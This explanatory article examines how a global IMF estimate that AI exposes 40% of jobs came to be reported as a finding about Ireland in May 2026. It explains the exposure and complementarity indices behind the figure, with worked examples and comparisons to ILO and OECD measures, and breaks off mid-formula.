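# The IMF's 2026 warning that AI could affect over 40% of Irish jobs

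## What the IMF said about Ireland in May 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a Washington-based organisation of member countries that lends to governments in financial difficulty and regularly reviews the economies of all its members. On 25 May 2026, a team of its economists finished a two-week visit to Dublin, published their preliminary findings on the Irish economy and took questions from reporters. By that afternoon, Irish radio was reporting that artificial intelligence (AI) could affect more than 40% of the country's jobs, by complementing or replacing the people who do them.

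The 40% figure is an estimate for the whole world that IMF researchers had published more than two years earlier. The visiting team wrote that Ireland is "relatively more exposed" to AI than many other advanced economies. A job is exposed in this sense when the abilities it uses overlap with what AI can do, and the worker may gain or lose as a result.

### The yearly review

The visit was part of an Article IV consultation, the IMF's regular and usually yearly review of a member's economy and policies, named after the article of the IMF's founding agreement that provides for it. According to a footnote in the IMF's *Ireland 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026), the published package for this review, a staff team visits the country, collects economic and financial information and discusses policy with officials. The team then returns to headquarters and writes a report, which the IMF's Executive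 Board uses as the basis for its discussion. The Board represents all the member countries, as the Government of Ireland explained in *Ministers Donohoe and Chambers welcome IMF assessment of Irish economy*, so its views carry more weight than those of the staff team.

Ireland joined the IMF in 1957 and drew the whole of a loan programme that ran from December 2010 to December 2013. It now owes nothing, so the 2026 advice came with no loan conditions and Irish ministers are free to decline it, as they sometimes do. The IMF team asked again for a binding national rule on public spending. In the staff report, the authorities replied politely but noted "limited political appetite" for one.

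Yan Sun, an assistant director in the IMF's European Department according to the Irish Examiner's *IMF calls for enhanced property tax and fewer Vat reductions*, led the 2026 team. The team was in Dublin from 12 to 25 May and met Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister and finance minister, as well as the public expenditure minister Jack Chambers, the governor of the central bank, trade unionists, members of parliament and people from the private sector. It published its concluding statement on the last day. The IMF puts a standard notice on these statements. The notice on the IMF's *Italy* (2026), published two days later, describes the contents as preliminary findings of IMF staff, whose views are not necessarily those of the Board.

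The full staff report on Ireland followed on 10 June. On 29 June the IMF announced that the Board had concluded the review without a meeting, under a procedure used when directors agree that a proposal needs no formal discussion. Irish newspaper and radio reports on 25 May were therefore based on the earliest and most provisional stage of the process, but the wording on AI hardly changed between May and June.

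### A small workforce and some very large employers

Fortune (2026) describes Ireland as a country of 5.3 million people where international companies dominate technology, banking and insurance. According to the Central Statistics Office, about 2.8 million people were in work in 2025. In a workforce that small, the decisions of a few foreign firms can matter a great deal.

Ireland's gross domestic product rose by 12.3% in 2025, while modified gross national income, which is designed to exclude the globalised operations of multinationals, rose by about 4%. Value added grew by 25% in the sectors dominated by multinationals, compared with less than 1% in the domestic sectors. The IMF team estimated that about half of Ireland's corporation tax in 2025, some €18 billion, could not be explained by the underlying domestic economy.

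The pharmaceutical industry accounts for around half of Irish goods exports but only about 2.5% of employment, on one estimate that the IMF team cites. The concern about AI is with other parts of the multinational economy, mainly information and communication technology (ICT) and finance, where staff do the kind of desk work that current AI systems can also do. A few large technology companies dominate computer services, which make up more than 60% of Ireland's services exports.

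### The written finding

*Irish economic resilience cannot be taken for granted*, from the national broadcaster RTÉ, has the longest quotations from the IMF team's concluding statement. The team called Ireland "relatively more exposed to AI than many advanced economies" and attributed this to its concentration of ICT, financial services and other knowledge-intensive industries. It added that AI could raise productivity substantially, provided workers keep retraining as demand moves towards digital and analytical skills.

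Paragraph 29 of the June staff report repeats the sentence on exposure word for word. It adds that the same industries "appear to be experiencing weaker employment growth, particularly among younger cohorts", citing research by Ireland's Department of Finance. That remark does not appear in the press quotations from May. The paragraph does not give a share of jobs, either Irish or global.

The annexes to the report don't give such a share either. They do contain percentages related to AI that could be mistaken for one, but these are the probabilities of events in the world economy. In a table of risks, the IMF economists gave a "disorderly AI correction" a high likelihood, which means a subjective probability of 30 to 50%, and an "AI acceleration" a medium one, which means 10 to 30%. The first scenario also fits oddly with the news from Dublin, because in it Irish workers suffer when AI disappoints.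 Investors lose faith in AI's promised productivity gains, markets fall, and multinationals retrench in Ireland, which lowers employment growth and tax receipts. The table has no separate entry for AI doing so well that it takes Irish workers' jobs, although the entry on acceleration does mention a need to support workers through the change.

RTÉ and the Irish Examiner between them quoted most of the text from the concluding statement that would become paragraph 29, and none of the quoted passages contains a percentage. The last line of the Examiner's article gave the 40% figure but attributed it to previous IMF research on jobs globally. This is fairly good evidence that the Irish news reports got the figure from somewhere other than the IMF team's written assessment of Ireland.

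The Board endorsed the staff appraisal, the closing part of the report, which is vaguer on AI than paragraph 29. The appraisal describes AI as a source of "both risks and opportunities" and recommends helping workers to adapt, but it does not compare Ireland with other advanced economies. So even the modest claim that Ireland is relatively exposed is, strictly speaking, the staff's rather than the Board's.

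### Yan Sun's answer to reporters

The 40% figure came up at the press briefing on 25 May. *AI Could Impact More Than 40% Of All Jobs In Ireland* (Monks, 2026), written for the Dublin station Radio Nova, gives the fullest account of the exchange. Sun told journalists that Ireland was in a good position to benefit from AI. She said the 40% figure was "at a global level" and could be higher for some advanced countries. Ireland's exposure, she said, was "definitely" higher than that of most advanced countries.

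She said "most" advanced economies, which is slightly stronger than the "many" in the written finding, though she may just have been speaking loosely. She ranked Ireland against other countries but gave no Irish figure in the remarks that Monks quotes.

Her answer does, in a sense, support the claim about "more than 40% of Irish jobs". If the world figure is 40%, some rich countries are above it, and Ireland is more exposed than most rich countries, then the Irish figure is very probably above 40% too. Other estimates are also above 40%. The IMF told European Union ministers in September 2026 that 60% of workers in advanced Europe face exposure to AI, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *IMF tells EU ministers AI could boost growth but increase economic strains* (2026). Slides by the Department of Finance (2026) give 63% for Ireland, from a study it published in June 2024.

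The headline figure is correct as a lower bound, but "more than 40%" suggests a result only slightly above 40%, which would put Ireland near the world average and well below its rich neighbours. Sun was making the opposite point. In a workforce of about 2.8 million, the difference between 40% and 63% is more than 600,000 jobs.

### How the number became Irish

Newstalk's *IMF warns that AI could impact over 40% of Irish jobs* (2026), a radio item timed at 16.28 on the day of the briefing, had already dropped the word "global". It also called the organisation the "Irish Monetary Fund". In a Radio Nova article, Monks paraphrased Sun as saying that 40% of Irish jobs would be complemented or replaced, but in the next paragraph quoted her saying that the figure was global.

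RTÉ led with the warning about Ireland's economic resilience and gave no figure for jobs. The Irish Examiner put property tax and VAT in its headline. The IMF's review was broad, covering mainly public spending, housing, energy and the tax base, with a few sentences on AI. The jobs figure that other outlets led with did not come from the review.

Monks's article also quotes Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, on the brink of "a technological revolution", the threat to high-skilled jobs and the need for social safety nets. The article doesn't date the quotations, so a reader would naturally assume she was commenting on Ireland that week. She wrote them in January 2024, in a blog post introducing the IMF study from which the 40% comes. The article's statement that about half of the affected workers would benefit, while the other half could see lower pay or in extreme cases lose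 their jobs, dates from the same time. The undated quotations made a worldwide estimate from 2024 look like a new finding about Ireland, backed by the head of the IMF.

The figure has continued to circulate. The Irish Times' *A slow-moving tsunami* (2026) reported that Georgieva called AI's effect on jobs "a slow-moving tsunami" on 12 October 2026, at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok. A day later, Human Resources Director's *Get ready for an AI jobs tsunami* (2026) repeated an IMF warning that 40% of jobs will be affected. Georgieva's Bangkok remarks came more than four months after the Dublin briefing and were not part of what the IMF said about Ireland in May.

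### The first political reaction

The Social Democrats, an opposition party, responded the same day. Sinéad Gibney, their enterprise spokesperson and a member of the parliamentary committee on AI, said the IMF had confirmed what her party had suspected for some time. She said the IMF had found that AI could affect "over 40% of jobs here" (Social Democrats, 2026). She said this was because the Irish economy is "relatively more exposed" than comparable ones.

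That sentence combines the number from the briefing with the phrase from the written statement, and wrongly treats Ireland's unusual mix of industries as the cause of the 40%. The 40% is the world average, so Ireland's mix of industries cannot explain it and, if anything, is a reason to expect a higher number. Gibney's political argument depends on the figure less than her wording suggests, because a government could owe redundant workers a plan whether the exposed share of jobs were 40% or 63%. She also pointed to job cuts that Meta and Oracle had announced for Ireland in the previous week, and complained that the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, had promised support for redundant workers without presenting a plan. She called on him to bring one to the committee.

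Ministers said less about jobs and AI. In a response carried in RTÉ's report on the assessment, Chambers spoke about controlling current spending and protecting investment in infrastructure. When the staff report came out, the Meath Chronicle's *Government welcomes IMF's annual report on the economy* (2026) printed statements from Chambers and Harris. Harris welcomed the report and discussed global risks, housing and the public finances, but did not mention AI. Chambers described AI as an opportunity for the public service and listed the plans and guidelines his department had issued for using it there.

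## What it means for a job to be exposed to AI

*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), the IMF study behind the headline figure, estimated that almost 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, and about 60% in advanced economies. The IMF publishes papers in this series to invite debate, and a notice at the front attributes the views to the authors alone.

The researchers took an exposure score for every occupation from three academics at American universities. They then chose their own cut-off, called the occupations above it highly exposed, and counted the people who work in them. The size of the headline figure depends heavily on that cut-off.

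### Scoring an occupation

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) devised the scores, called AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*. They began with ten applications of AI: abstract strategy games, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition and recognising instruments in recorded music. These were the categories in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that tracked AI, had recorded progress since 2010.

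They took human abilities from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation by 52 abilities, from inductive reasoning to static strength. They surveyed gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk about how closely each AI application relates to each ability, and turned the answers into a score between 0 and 1 for every pair. *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, an earlier IMF working paper by Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), gives the example of oral comprehension, which scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten scores, so it can range from 0 to 10.

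O*NET also rates how important each ability is in an occupation (on a scale up to 5) and what level of it the work demands (on a scale up to 7). Felten and colleagues divided each rating by its maximum, so that the two count equally. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, with more weight on the abilities that matter more:

AIOE = Σ (A × L × I) ÷ Σ (L × I)

Here A is an ability's exposure to AI, L and I are its level and importance in the occupation, and Σ means "add up over all 52 abilities".

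Take a payroll clerk and a roofer, and pretend that work draws on only three abilities. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Ability | Exposure (A) | Payroll clerk (L × I) | Roofer (L × I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 7 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 |
| Manual dexterity | 5 | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Static strength | 4 | 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.50 |
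| Total weight | | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The clerk's score is (7 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.10 + 4 × 0) ÷ 0.50, which is 3.3 ÷ 0.50, or 6.6. The roofer's is (7 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.50) ÷ 1.00, or 4.7, so the clerk is more exposed.

Without the division at the end, the roofer would score higher, by 4.7 to 3.3, only because roofing makes heavier demands on more abilities. Felten and colleagues had this problem with surgeons, who use a very wide range of mental and physical abilities. Before the division, surgeons had the third-highest total of any occupation and physicists the fourth. Afterwards, physicists ranked 61st and surgeons 387th, close to the middle of the list.

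The roofer's 4.7 is also well above zero, as are real scores. *The emerging impact of AI on employment patterns in Ireland*, a Department of Finance presentation (Hrynczuk, 2026), charts scores between about 5 and 7 for occupations from sports players to psychologists. Every job overlaps with AI to some degree, and the differences between jobs are fairly modest. Felten and colleagues rescaled their published scores so that the average occupation gets 0. This makes the gaps easier to compare, but it also makes it easy to forget that a job with a negative score still has some exposure.

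Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries have the highest exposure scores in the American data, and dancers and fitness trainers have the lowest. Mental abilities explain most but not all of this ranking. They make up 80% of the abilities O*NET lists for both accountants and mathematical technicians, but accountants are at the 99th percentile of exposure and mathematical technicians are only at the 68th. The accountants' other abilities are nearly all sensory, such as hearing and speech perception, and these are more closely related to AI than the physical abilities that make up much of the rest for technicians.

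Exposure scores do not separate workers whom AI will assist from those it will replace, so the IMF researchers added another measure, complementarity.

### From scores to 40%

Cazzaniga and colleagues called an occupation highly exposed if it scored above the median for all occupations. They matched the American scores to an international classification of occupations and applied them to employment data from the United Nations' International Labour Organization, which cover 142 countries and 72 broad occupational groups. For each country, they calculated the share of workers in groups above the median. They then averaged these shares, giving more weight to countries with more people of working age.

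The estimated share of jobs exposed to AI was 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. The world figure is close to the one for emerging markets, which is unsurprising because that group includes China and India.

Countries differ in exposure mostly because they have different mixes of occupations. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that professionals, nearly all of them in highly exposed occupations, make up almost 30% of British workers. In India, more than 30% of workers are in agriculture, where exposure is low.

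Averages hide how widely exposure varies among the advanced economies. A footnote in Cazzaniga and colleagues puts the share of workers in low-exposure occupations between 22.5% and 53.6%, so the highly exposed share runs from about 46% to 78%. Ireland is one of those economies, so its share was certainly above 40% by the IMF researchers' method.

### Why the cut-off matters so much

Splitting an exposure index at its median classes half of all occupations as highly exposed, whatever technology the index covers. The share of a country's workers in highly exposed occupations differs from 50% only because workers are unevenly spread across occupations.

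In a hypothetical country with ten occupations and ten workers in each, five occupations score above the median for AI exposure, so 50% of workers are highly exposed. If twenty of those workers move from office jobs to farm jobs below the median, the share drops to 30%. If AI then improves and every occupation's score doubles, the share stays at 30% because the same five occupations are still above the median.

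The share of jobs counted as exposed can also change a great deal if researchers move the threshold, even when AI and the workforce stay the same. Pizzinelli and colleagues plotted employment at every level of the index, and their results can be compared with those of Cazzaniga and colleagues, who used the median as the threshold.

| Occupations that count as highly exposed | UK workers | Brazilian workers | Indian workers |
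|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60% of the ranking | about 75% | about 50% | about 30% |
| Top 50% (the IMF's line) | almost 70% | 41% | 26% |
| Top 20% | 40% | under 15% | under 15% |

All three rows use the same scores. The middle row uses a convenient and conventional cutoff rather than one based on a finding about AI. If the IMF had drawn the line at the top fifth, its figure would have been much smaller and just as well founded.

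Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledged this in October 2023, writing that the index was "not apt to provide a headline figure" for how many workers are exposed in absolute terms, and that attempting one would be imprudent while AI was changing so fast. All five co-wrote the January 2024 paper with three others, and it opens with such a figure. That paper later explains that its measures and thresholds are relative. But its summary describes 40% of employment as "exposed to AI", where the main text has the more careful "in high-exposure occupations", and the summary's wording is the one that spread.

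Two papers published three months apart classify surgeons differently. Pizzinelli and colleagues put them in the low-exposure half, while Cazzaniga and colleagues list them among their examples of highly exposed professionals. An occupation in the middle of the ranking can fall in either half depending on how researchers convert and group the data.

The comparison between countries is much more reliable. Britain is ahead of Brazil and Brazil ahead of India in the first two rows of the table, and the curves that Pizzinelli and colleagues drew show the same order at the top of the ranking. Yan Sun ranked Ireland above most advanced economies, which is the kind of claim a relative index supports best. The index gives the least support to claims like the 40% figure in the headlines.

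### What the index leaves out

Felten and colleagues published their index a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, and it reflects the AI of that time. Two of the ten applications are types of game, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's tracking project had been less active since 2017. The index also covers only narrow AI, their term for software that finds patterns in data and makes predictions. Pizzinelli and colleagues point out that this excludes software that can think and act on its own or that controls robots. By October 2026, the IMF's managing director was listing the building of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, among the new jobs AI had created.

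The index is less dated than this suggests, because half of the list (reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition and image generation) describes what people now use chatbots for. Felten and colleagues also found that leaving out some of the applications barely changed the scores, since all ten relate mainly to mental and sensory abilities. They later made a version for language models alone, and Pizzinelli and colleagues found that it correlates positively with the original. The original also correlates positively with the economist Michael Webb's patent-based index, but negatively with one by Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs. Pizzinelli and colleagues had to reconstruct the Goldman Sachs index from a written description, and they advise caution. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, compared the available measures for a study of American workers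 and still chose AIOE.

This is a decent defence of the ranking, which is all the median cut-off uses. But it doesn't cover robots. If machines that can see and handle objects become common on building sites, some manual occupations would move up the ranking and others would have to move down. The index also can't show that AI has become better at everything at once.

A high score also does not mean that any employer will use AI for the work. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a review of exposure measures, notes that they leave out wages, the cost of adopting the technology, regulation and how firms organise themselves. Software may be able to do a task that a person does more cheaply. Productivity gains may also lower prices, raise demand and create jobs. Nor does a low score mean that a job is safe. An index of abilities would have rated typewriter mechanics, the ILO's example,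 as fairly safe because a computer could not clean typebars or align keys, but their work disappeared when offices stopped using typewriters.

Felten and colleagues could reply that they never set out to measure adoption, and that their scores correlate with it anyway, since American job advertisements ask for AI skills more often in occupations with higher scores. Cazzaniga and colleagues list cost and the speed of adoption among the factors their framework leaves out. Both points defend the index against a charge of error, but they do not justify reading 40% as a forecast of lost jobs, which the ILO review explicitly rules out. The review recommends treating exposure as an early warning that the content of a job may change, and checking it against data on employment, wages and the use of AI at work.

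The most difficult objection is that the method treats everyone in an occupation alike. A clerk who spends the day on the phone to upset customers and one who copies figures between spreadsheets are rated equally exposed. For most countries the method uses only 72 occupational groups, so even quite different occupations get the same rating. It also assumes that an occupation involves the same abilities in every country, because it relies on O*NET, which describes American jobs.

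Pizzinelli and colleagues defend the international comparison by arguing that a job's essential activities vary less between countries than the equipment does. They add that where the equipment is very different, statisticians already classify the work as a different occupation. For example, a worker in a factory with few machines counts as a manufacturing labourer, while one in a mechanised factory counts as a machine operator.

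Later evidence weakens this defence. *Workers' exposure to AI across development* (2025) attributes about 47% of the variation in exposure between countries to differences in what people in the same occupation do, particularly in highly skilled occupations. It traces these differences mainly to how intensively workers use computers and other digital technology. An accountant who keeps paper ledgers, for example, is less exposed than the average American accountant. The paper finds that accounting for these differences considerably widens the gap in exposure between rich and poor countries.

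If that is right, the IMF's method overstates exposure in poorer countries, and the world figure of 40% is probably too high even by the IMF's own definition of exposure. The 60% figure for advanced economies is more reliable, because work there is more like work in the United States. Ireland is a rich country with many American employers, so the American descriptions probably fit its jobs reasonably well.

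### Newer measures and their totals

Researchers have produced several alternatives since 2024, and their totals differ widely. The most prominent is the ILO's own index, revised in 2025. The working paper that presents it, *Generative AI and jobs*, estimates that one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The share is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. Worldwide, 3.3% of workers are in the most exposed category.

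The ILO index measures exposure differently. Párraga Pérez (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, a summary for a European Union website, explains that the researchers used Polish labour data, worker surveys and expert reviews to sort occupations into four levels by how automatable their tasks are. An occupation's level therefore depends on its own tasks, not its rank among other occupations, so progress in AI can raise the total number of exposed occupations. Between the 2023 and 2025 versions, some heavily digital occupations became more exposed as AI improved at specialised work.

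The IMF estimates that AI exposes 60% of jobs in rich countries and 40% worldwide. The ILO's figures are 34% and 25%, or 3.3% worldwide if only the most exposed jobs count. The ILO expects most of the affected jobs to change rather than disappear, because they include tasks that still need a person. UN News still ran a headline much like the Irish ones, *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), though the article explained that transformation was more likely.

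The ILO and the World Bank have since returned to the problem of job titles that mean different things in different places. *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026), their joint paper covering 135 countries, finds that, based on the mix of occupations alone, developing economies have less work that AI could automate than advanced economies do, but a similar amount that it could assist. In its announcement, the ILO warned that disruption in developing countries may arrive before productivity gains because of poor digital access and differences in how people work.

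The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, took another approach in 2026. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares what current AI systems can do with what each occupation requires, and treats a smaller gap as higher exposure. It covers nine areas, which Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists as language, social interaction, problem-solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. Including the last two corrects one of AIOE's weaknesses, because an occupation that involves little reading or writing can still be exposed to robots.

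The OECD researchers find that AI comes closest to doing routine information processing and administrative work, and is furthest from doing work that calls for judgement in context, understanding of other people and responsibility. AIOE, by contrast, ranks judges sixth and psychologists twelfth for exposure. Much of the disagreement is probably about definitions. The IMF researchers count judges as highly exposed, then use complementarity to explain why judges are likely to keep their jobs, whereas the OECD measure includes responsibility and judgement from the start.

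The OECD estimates that 27% of employment in OECD countries is in the occupations at highest risk of automation, according to a September report by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, 2026). Risk of automation is a narrower idea than exposure, so this figure is not directly comparable with the IMF's 60%, but the two are easy to confuse in a news report.

Other researchers have tried to measure what people already do with AI. Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk* describes an index of "observed exposure", which combines what language models could do in theory with evidence of how they are used. It gives higher scores to tasks that the models already automate at work. Computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts rank among the most exposed. Actual use is still far below what is technically possible, so the index is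 a useful corrective to AIOE for the next year or two but a poor guide to how the technology will eventually be used.

The measures disagree even on whether well-paid or badly paid workers are more exposed. In the ILO review's comparison, an influential pre-ChatGPT index by Frey and Osborne has a correlation of −0.56 between exposure and wages, so low-paid jobs look more at risk. The index by Felten and colleagues has the highest correlation, at 0.54. Most of the newer measures fall between the two but are positive, so there is now reasonable agreement that AI reaches further into well-paid office work than earlier automation did. There is much less agreement on how many jobs are exposed. Hrynczuk gives a range of 18% to 40% for estimates of global exposure, which puts the IMF's figure at the top.

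### The same figures in autumn 2026

The IMF has nevertheless kept its numbers. In September 2026, it gave EU finance ministers a background note for their informal meeting in Dublin, *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), which covers jobs, public services, energy and geopolitics. The note puts the share of jobs exposed to AI at 60% in advanced European economies, 45% in emerging Europe and 40% worldwide. The 27 advanced European economies include Ireland but also Britain, Norway and Switzerland, so they are not the same 27 countries as the European Union. The note's chart is based on the 2024 paper and ILO employment data.

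The note says that the net effect on the number of jobs remains uncertain. It also warns that AI is taking over some of the routine tasks with which people used to start their careers. The 2024 paper did not emphasise this concern and said that younger workers were likely to adapt more easily. The note's message to the ministers was that workers would need retraining, income support and fewer obstacles to moving between countries.

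A month later, Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, wrote that "roughly 40 percent of jobs globally are exposed to AI", and about 60% in advanced economies. Her article links the figure to the January 2024 paper. She also described the capabilities of the leading AI models as growing rapidly, but the share of exposed jobs could not have grown with them because the cut-off for exposure is the median. Even a new calculation would produce a different share only if workers had changed occupations or if AI had advanced unevenly enough to change how occupations rank.

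## How exposed jobs are divided into complemented and replaced

The 40% in the IMF's May warning includes both jobs that AI could complement and jobs it could replace. It covers a judge who gets legal research done faster as well as a telephone salesperson who loses the job to a chatbot. To tell these cases apart, the IMF researchers gave every occupation a second score, complementarity, which estimates how likely AI is to assist workers rather than replace them.

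Pizzinelli and colleagues devised the score in 2023 to rate the social and physical setting of a job. Other economists had tried to separate complemented jobs from replaced ones by asking which of a job's tasks software could do. Pizzinelli and colleagues objected that, while AI is still improving, nobody can say what it will be able to do unsupervised, and that whether a job survives depends only partly on its tasks.

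### The complementarity score

O*NET, the American database on which the exposure index is based, rates occupations on 57 features of the work setting. Pizzinelli and colleagues picked 11 of these, added the amount of training an occupation requires, and grouped the 12 into six components.

| Component | Ingredients | Why it should protect the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face contact; public speaking | Juries and patients may want to deal with a person |
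| Responsibility | For outcomes; for other people's health | Someone has to answer for the result |
| Physical conditions | Working outdoors; physical closeness to others | Replacing the worker would take costly machinery as well as software |
| Criticality | Consequences of errors; freedom to decide; frequency of decisions | Society will want a person to oversee grave decisions |
| Routine | How little of the job machines already do; how unstructured it is | Unstructured work is hard to turn into a procedure |
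| Skills | Education, training and experience required | Long training leaves room to teach people to use AI |

Each of the 11 features has a score from 0 to 100. O*NET rates training from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied that rating by 20. They averaged the scores within each component, then averaged the six components and divided by 100. The result, written θ (theta), runs from 0.31 for people who cut and trim materials by hand to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58.

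The researchers took a plain average out of caution, because they knew little about how employers would adopt AI. The average still gives more weight to some features than others. Required training is a component by itself and makes up a sixth of the score, while the consequences of errors share a component with two other features and make up an eighteenth. Training therefore counts three times as much as the consequences of errors, which is hard to guess from the researchers' examples of pilots and doctors.

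The researchers acknowledge that they chose the features using their own judgement. They tested this choice by leaving out one component at a time and concluded that no single one dominates. Slides from an IMF (2024) webinar report the same result, but add that training clearly affects the scores of managers, professionals and technicians.

### From exposure to C-AIOE

Pizzinelli and colleagues then used θ to lower each occupation's exposure score (AIOE). They called the result the complementarity-adjusted score, or C-AIOE:

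C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θmin))

Here θmin is the lowest complementarity of any occupation, 0.31. The adjustment leaves that occupation's exposure unchanged and reduces the exposure of surgeons, who have the highest complementarity, by 47%. A higher C-AIOE is meant to indicate a greater risk of replacement.

In an example with invented scores, a barrister and a telephone salesperson both have an AIOE of 6.5. Pizzinelli and colleagues did find that American lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure but very different complementarity.

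| Component | Barrister | Telephone salesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 75 | 45 |
| Responsibility | 45 | 35 |
| Physical conditions | 20 | 30 |
| Criticality | 70 | 50 |
| Routine | 80 | 40 |
| Skills | 100 | 40 |
| Average ÷ 100 (θ) | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The barrister's 70 for criticality might be the average of 60 for the consequences of errors, 80 for freedom to decide and 70 for the frequency of decisions. The barrister and the salesperson both have an exposure score of 6.5 before adjustment. The barrister's C-AIOE is 6.5 × (1 − 0.34), or 4.3, and the salesperson's is 6.5 × (1 − 0.09), or 5.9. The barrister's θ is above the median of 0.58, while the salesperson's is well below it.

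Irish exposure scores run only from about 5 to 7, so the most exposed job scores 1.4 times as high as the least exposed, while the adjustment for complementarity can nearly halve a score. C-AIOE therefore depends more on complementarity than on exposure, and a manual job that AI barely affects can be rated riskier than a doctor's. *Artificial intelligence and income inequality in Ireland* (Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Economic and Social Research Institute and the Department of Finance, calculates C-AIOE for broad groups of Irish occupations. General and keyboard clerks score highest, as one would expect, and health professionals score lowest, below every group of manual workers. Their position below manual workers probably reflects the ranges of the two scales more than any real danger to labourers from AI.

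### The four groups

The researchers split occupations at the median of exposure and again at the median of θ. The claim that half of exposed workers gain comes from this simpler split, not from C-AIOE.

| | Low complementarity | High complementarity |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure | Demand for workers may fall (telemarketers, clerical workers) | Workers may become more productive (lawyers, judges) |
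| Low exposure | Little direct effect (dishwashers, dancers) | Little direct effect, though AI may still help (surgeons) |

Complementarity matters much less in the bottom row, because AI overlaps little with the work in the first place.

Hrynczuk applies the same diagram to Ireland. In his slides, he describes the dividing lines as the medians of AIOE and C-AIOE, but his chart plots exposure against complementarity itself, as the IMF's does, so "C-AIOE" is probably a wording mistake.

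### Judges, doctors, accountants and telephone salespeople

Telephone salespeople are the easiest occupation on the Irish chart to classify. They talk to people all day, but not face to face, and software can describe products and record customers' details. RTÉ's *Almost a third of jobs could be negatively impacted by AI*, a report on the Irish government's 2024 research, lists them among the jobs at risk.

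Judges are the IMF researchers' favourite example of a highly exposed job that is protected from replacement. In slides presenting their paper, Cazzaniga and colleagues describe judges as "shielded by societal norms and laws". But none of the score's twelve components measures legal protection directly, so the score reflects it only through things like responsibility and freedom to decide. The Irish chart also treats barristers and judges as one occupation, although judges are a small minority of it and are better protected. Ireland's constitution requires judges to administer justice, but no law stops clients from paying for fewer hours of a barrister's research.

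Doctors score highly on almost all the factors the researchers chose: training, closeness to patients, responsibility for health and the seriousness of errors. Their exposure to AI is less certain, because surgeons are so close to the median. Crossing the median would move surgeons between the group that gains from AI and the group it hardly affects, but neither group is at risk.

Accountants are the hardest to classify. They train for years, and the law reserves the auditing of company accounts for approved auditors, yet RTÉ's report places them in the at-risk group. This is probably because they do desk work, which scores low on physical conditions and on responsibility for other people's health. Cazzaniga and colleagues give a precedent for the pessimistic view, noting that accountancy was fairly high-skilled work before calculators became common, and that calculators then reduced the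 number of accountants.

RTÉ's report puts laboratory technicians in the same group, which is less convincing. They handle samples and equipment, but the component for physical conditions covers only working outdoors and being close to other people, so it doesn't count this manual work.

### Where "half" comes from

Cazzaniga and colleagues wrote that AI may harm about half of exposed jobs in advanced economies, while the rest could benefit from higher productivity. The IMF's September 2026 note for European finance ministers, *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy*, repeated that AI can complement workers in about half of highly exposed jobs.

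"About half" is a loose approximation. The slides by Cazzaniga and colleagues put 27% of jobs in advanced economies in the complemented group and 33% in the at-risk group, so 55% of exposed jobs are at risk. That share is 60% in emerging markets, where 16% of all jobs are complemented and 24% are at risk, and almost 70% in low-income countries, where the figures are 8% and 18%. Ireland's official estimates put slightly more of the exposed jobs in the complemented group than in the at-risk group.

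More seriously, the method would produce a nearly even split almost regardless of the facts. By definition, half of all occupations score above the median for complementarity. If complementarity had no connection with exposure, about half of the exposed occupations would score above the median too. The 50:50 split is therefore weak evidence about how many workers will gain. As with exposure, comparing groups of workers is more informative than looking at the total. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that at-risk jobs are spread fairly evenly across the earnings scale, while complemented jobs cluster near the top. In Britain, more than 50% of graduates are in complemented occupations, compared with 17% of workers with the least schooling. At-risk occupations employ 36% of graduates and 26% of the least-schooled workers.

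Even if the split were exact, getting from a high θ to a better-off worker would take several more steps:

1. Society will keep people in charge in occupations with high complementarity.
2. Those people will use AI to produce more.
3. Because they produce more, they will earn more.
4. Employers will still want at least as many of them.

For the other half of exposed jobs, the reasoning is that nothing stops AI from taking over much of the work, so employers need fewer people and either cut jobs or pay less. The complementarity score relates mainly to the first step, though its training component partly relates to the second. It doesn't measure pay or demand for what the workers produce.

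### Whether people will stay in charge

Pizzinelli and colleagues think society is unlikely to hand over work fully to AI where errors have serious consequences, as in flying an aircraft or diagnosing a disease. They also wrote that as AI becomes more precise and people trust it more, it may replace workers even in highly skilled and responsible occupations. People could also become more opposed to this if the technology proves unreliable or provokes a backlash, and some societies may object less than others.

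To allow for this, they put a weight, w, into the formula:

C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − w × (θ − θmin))

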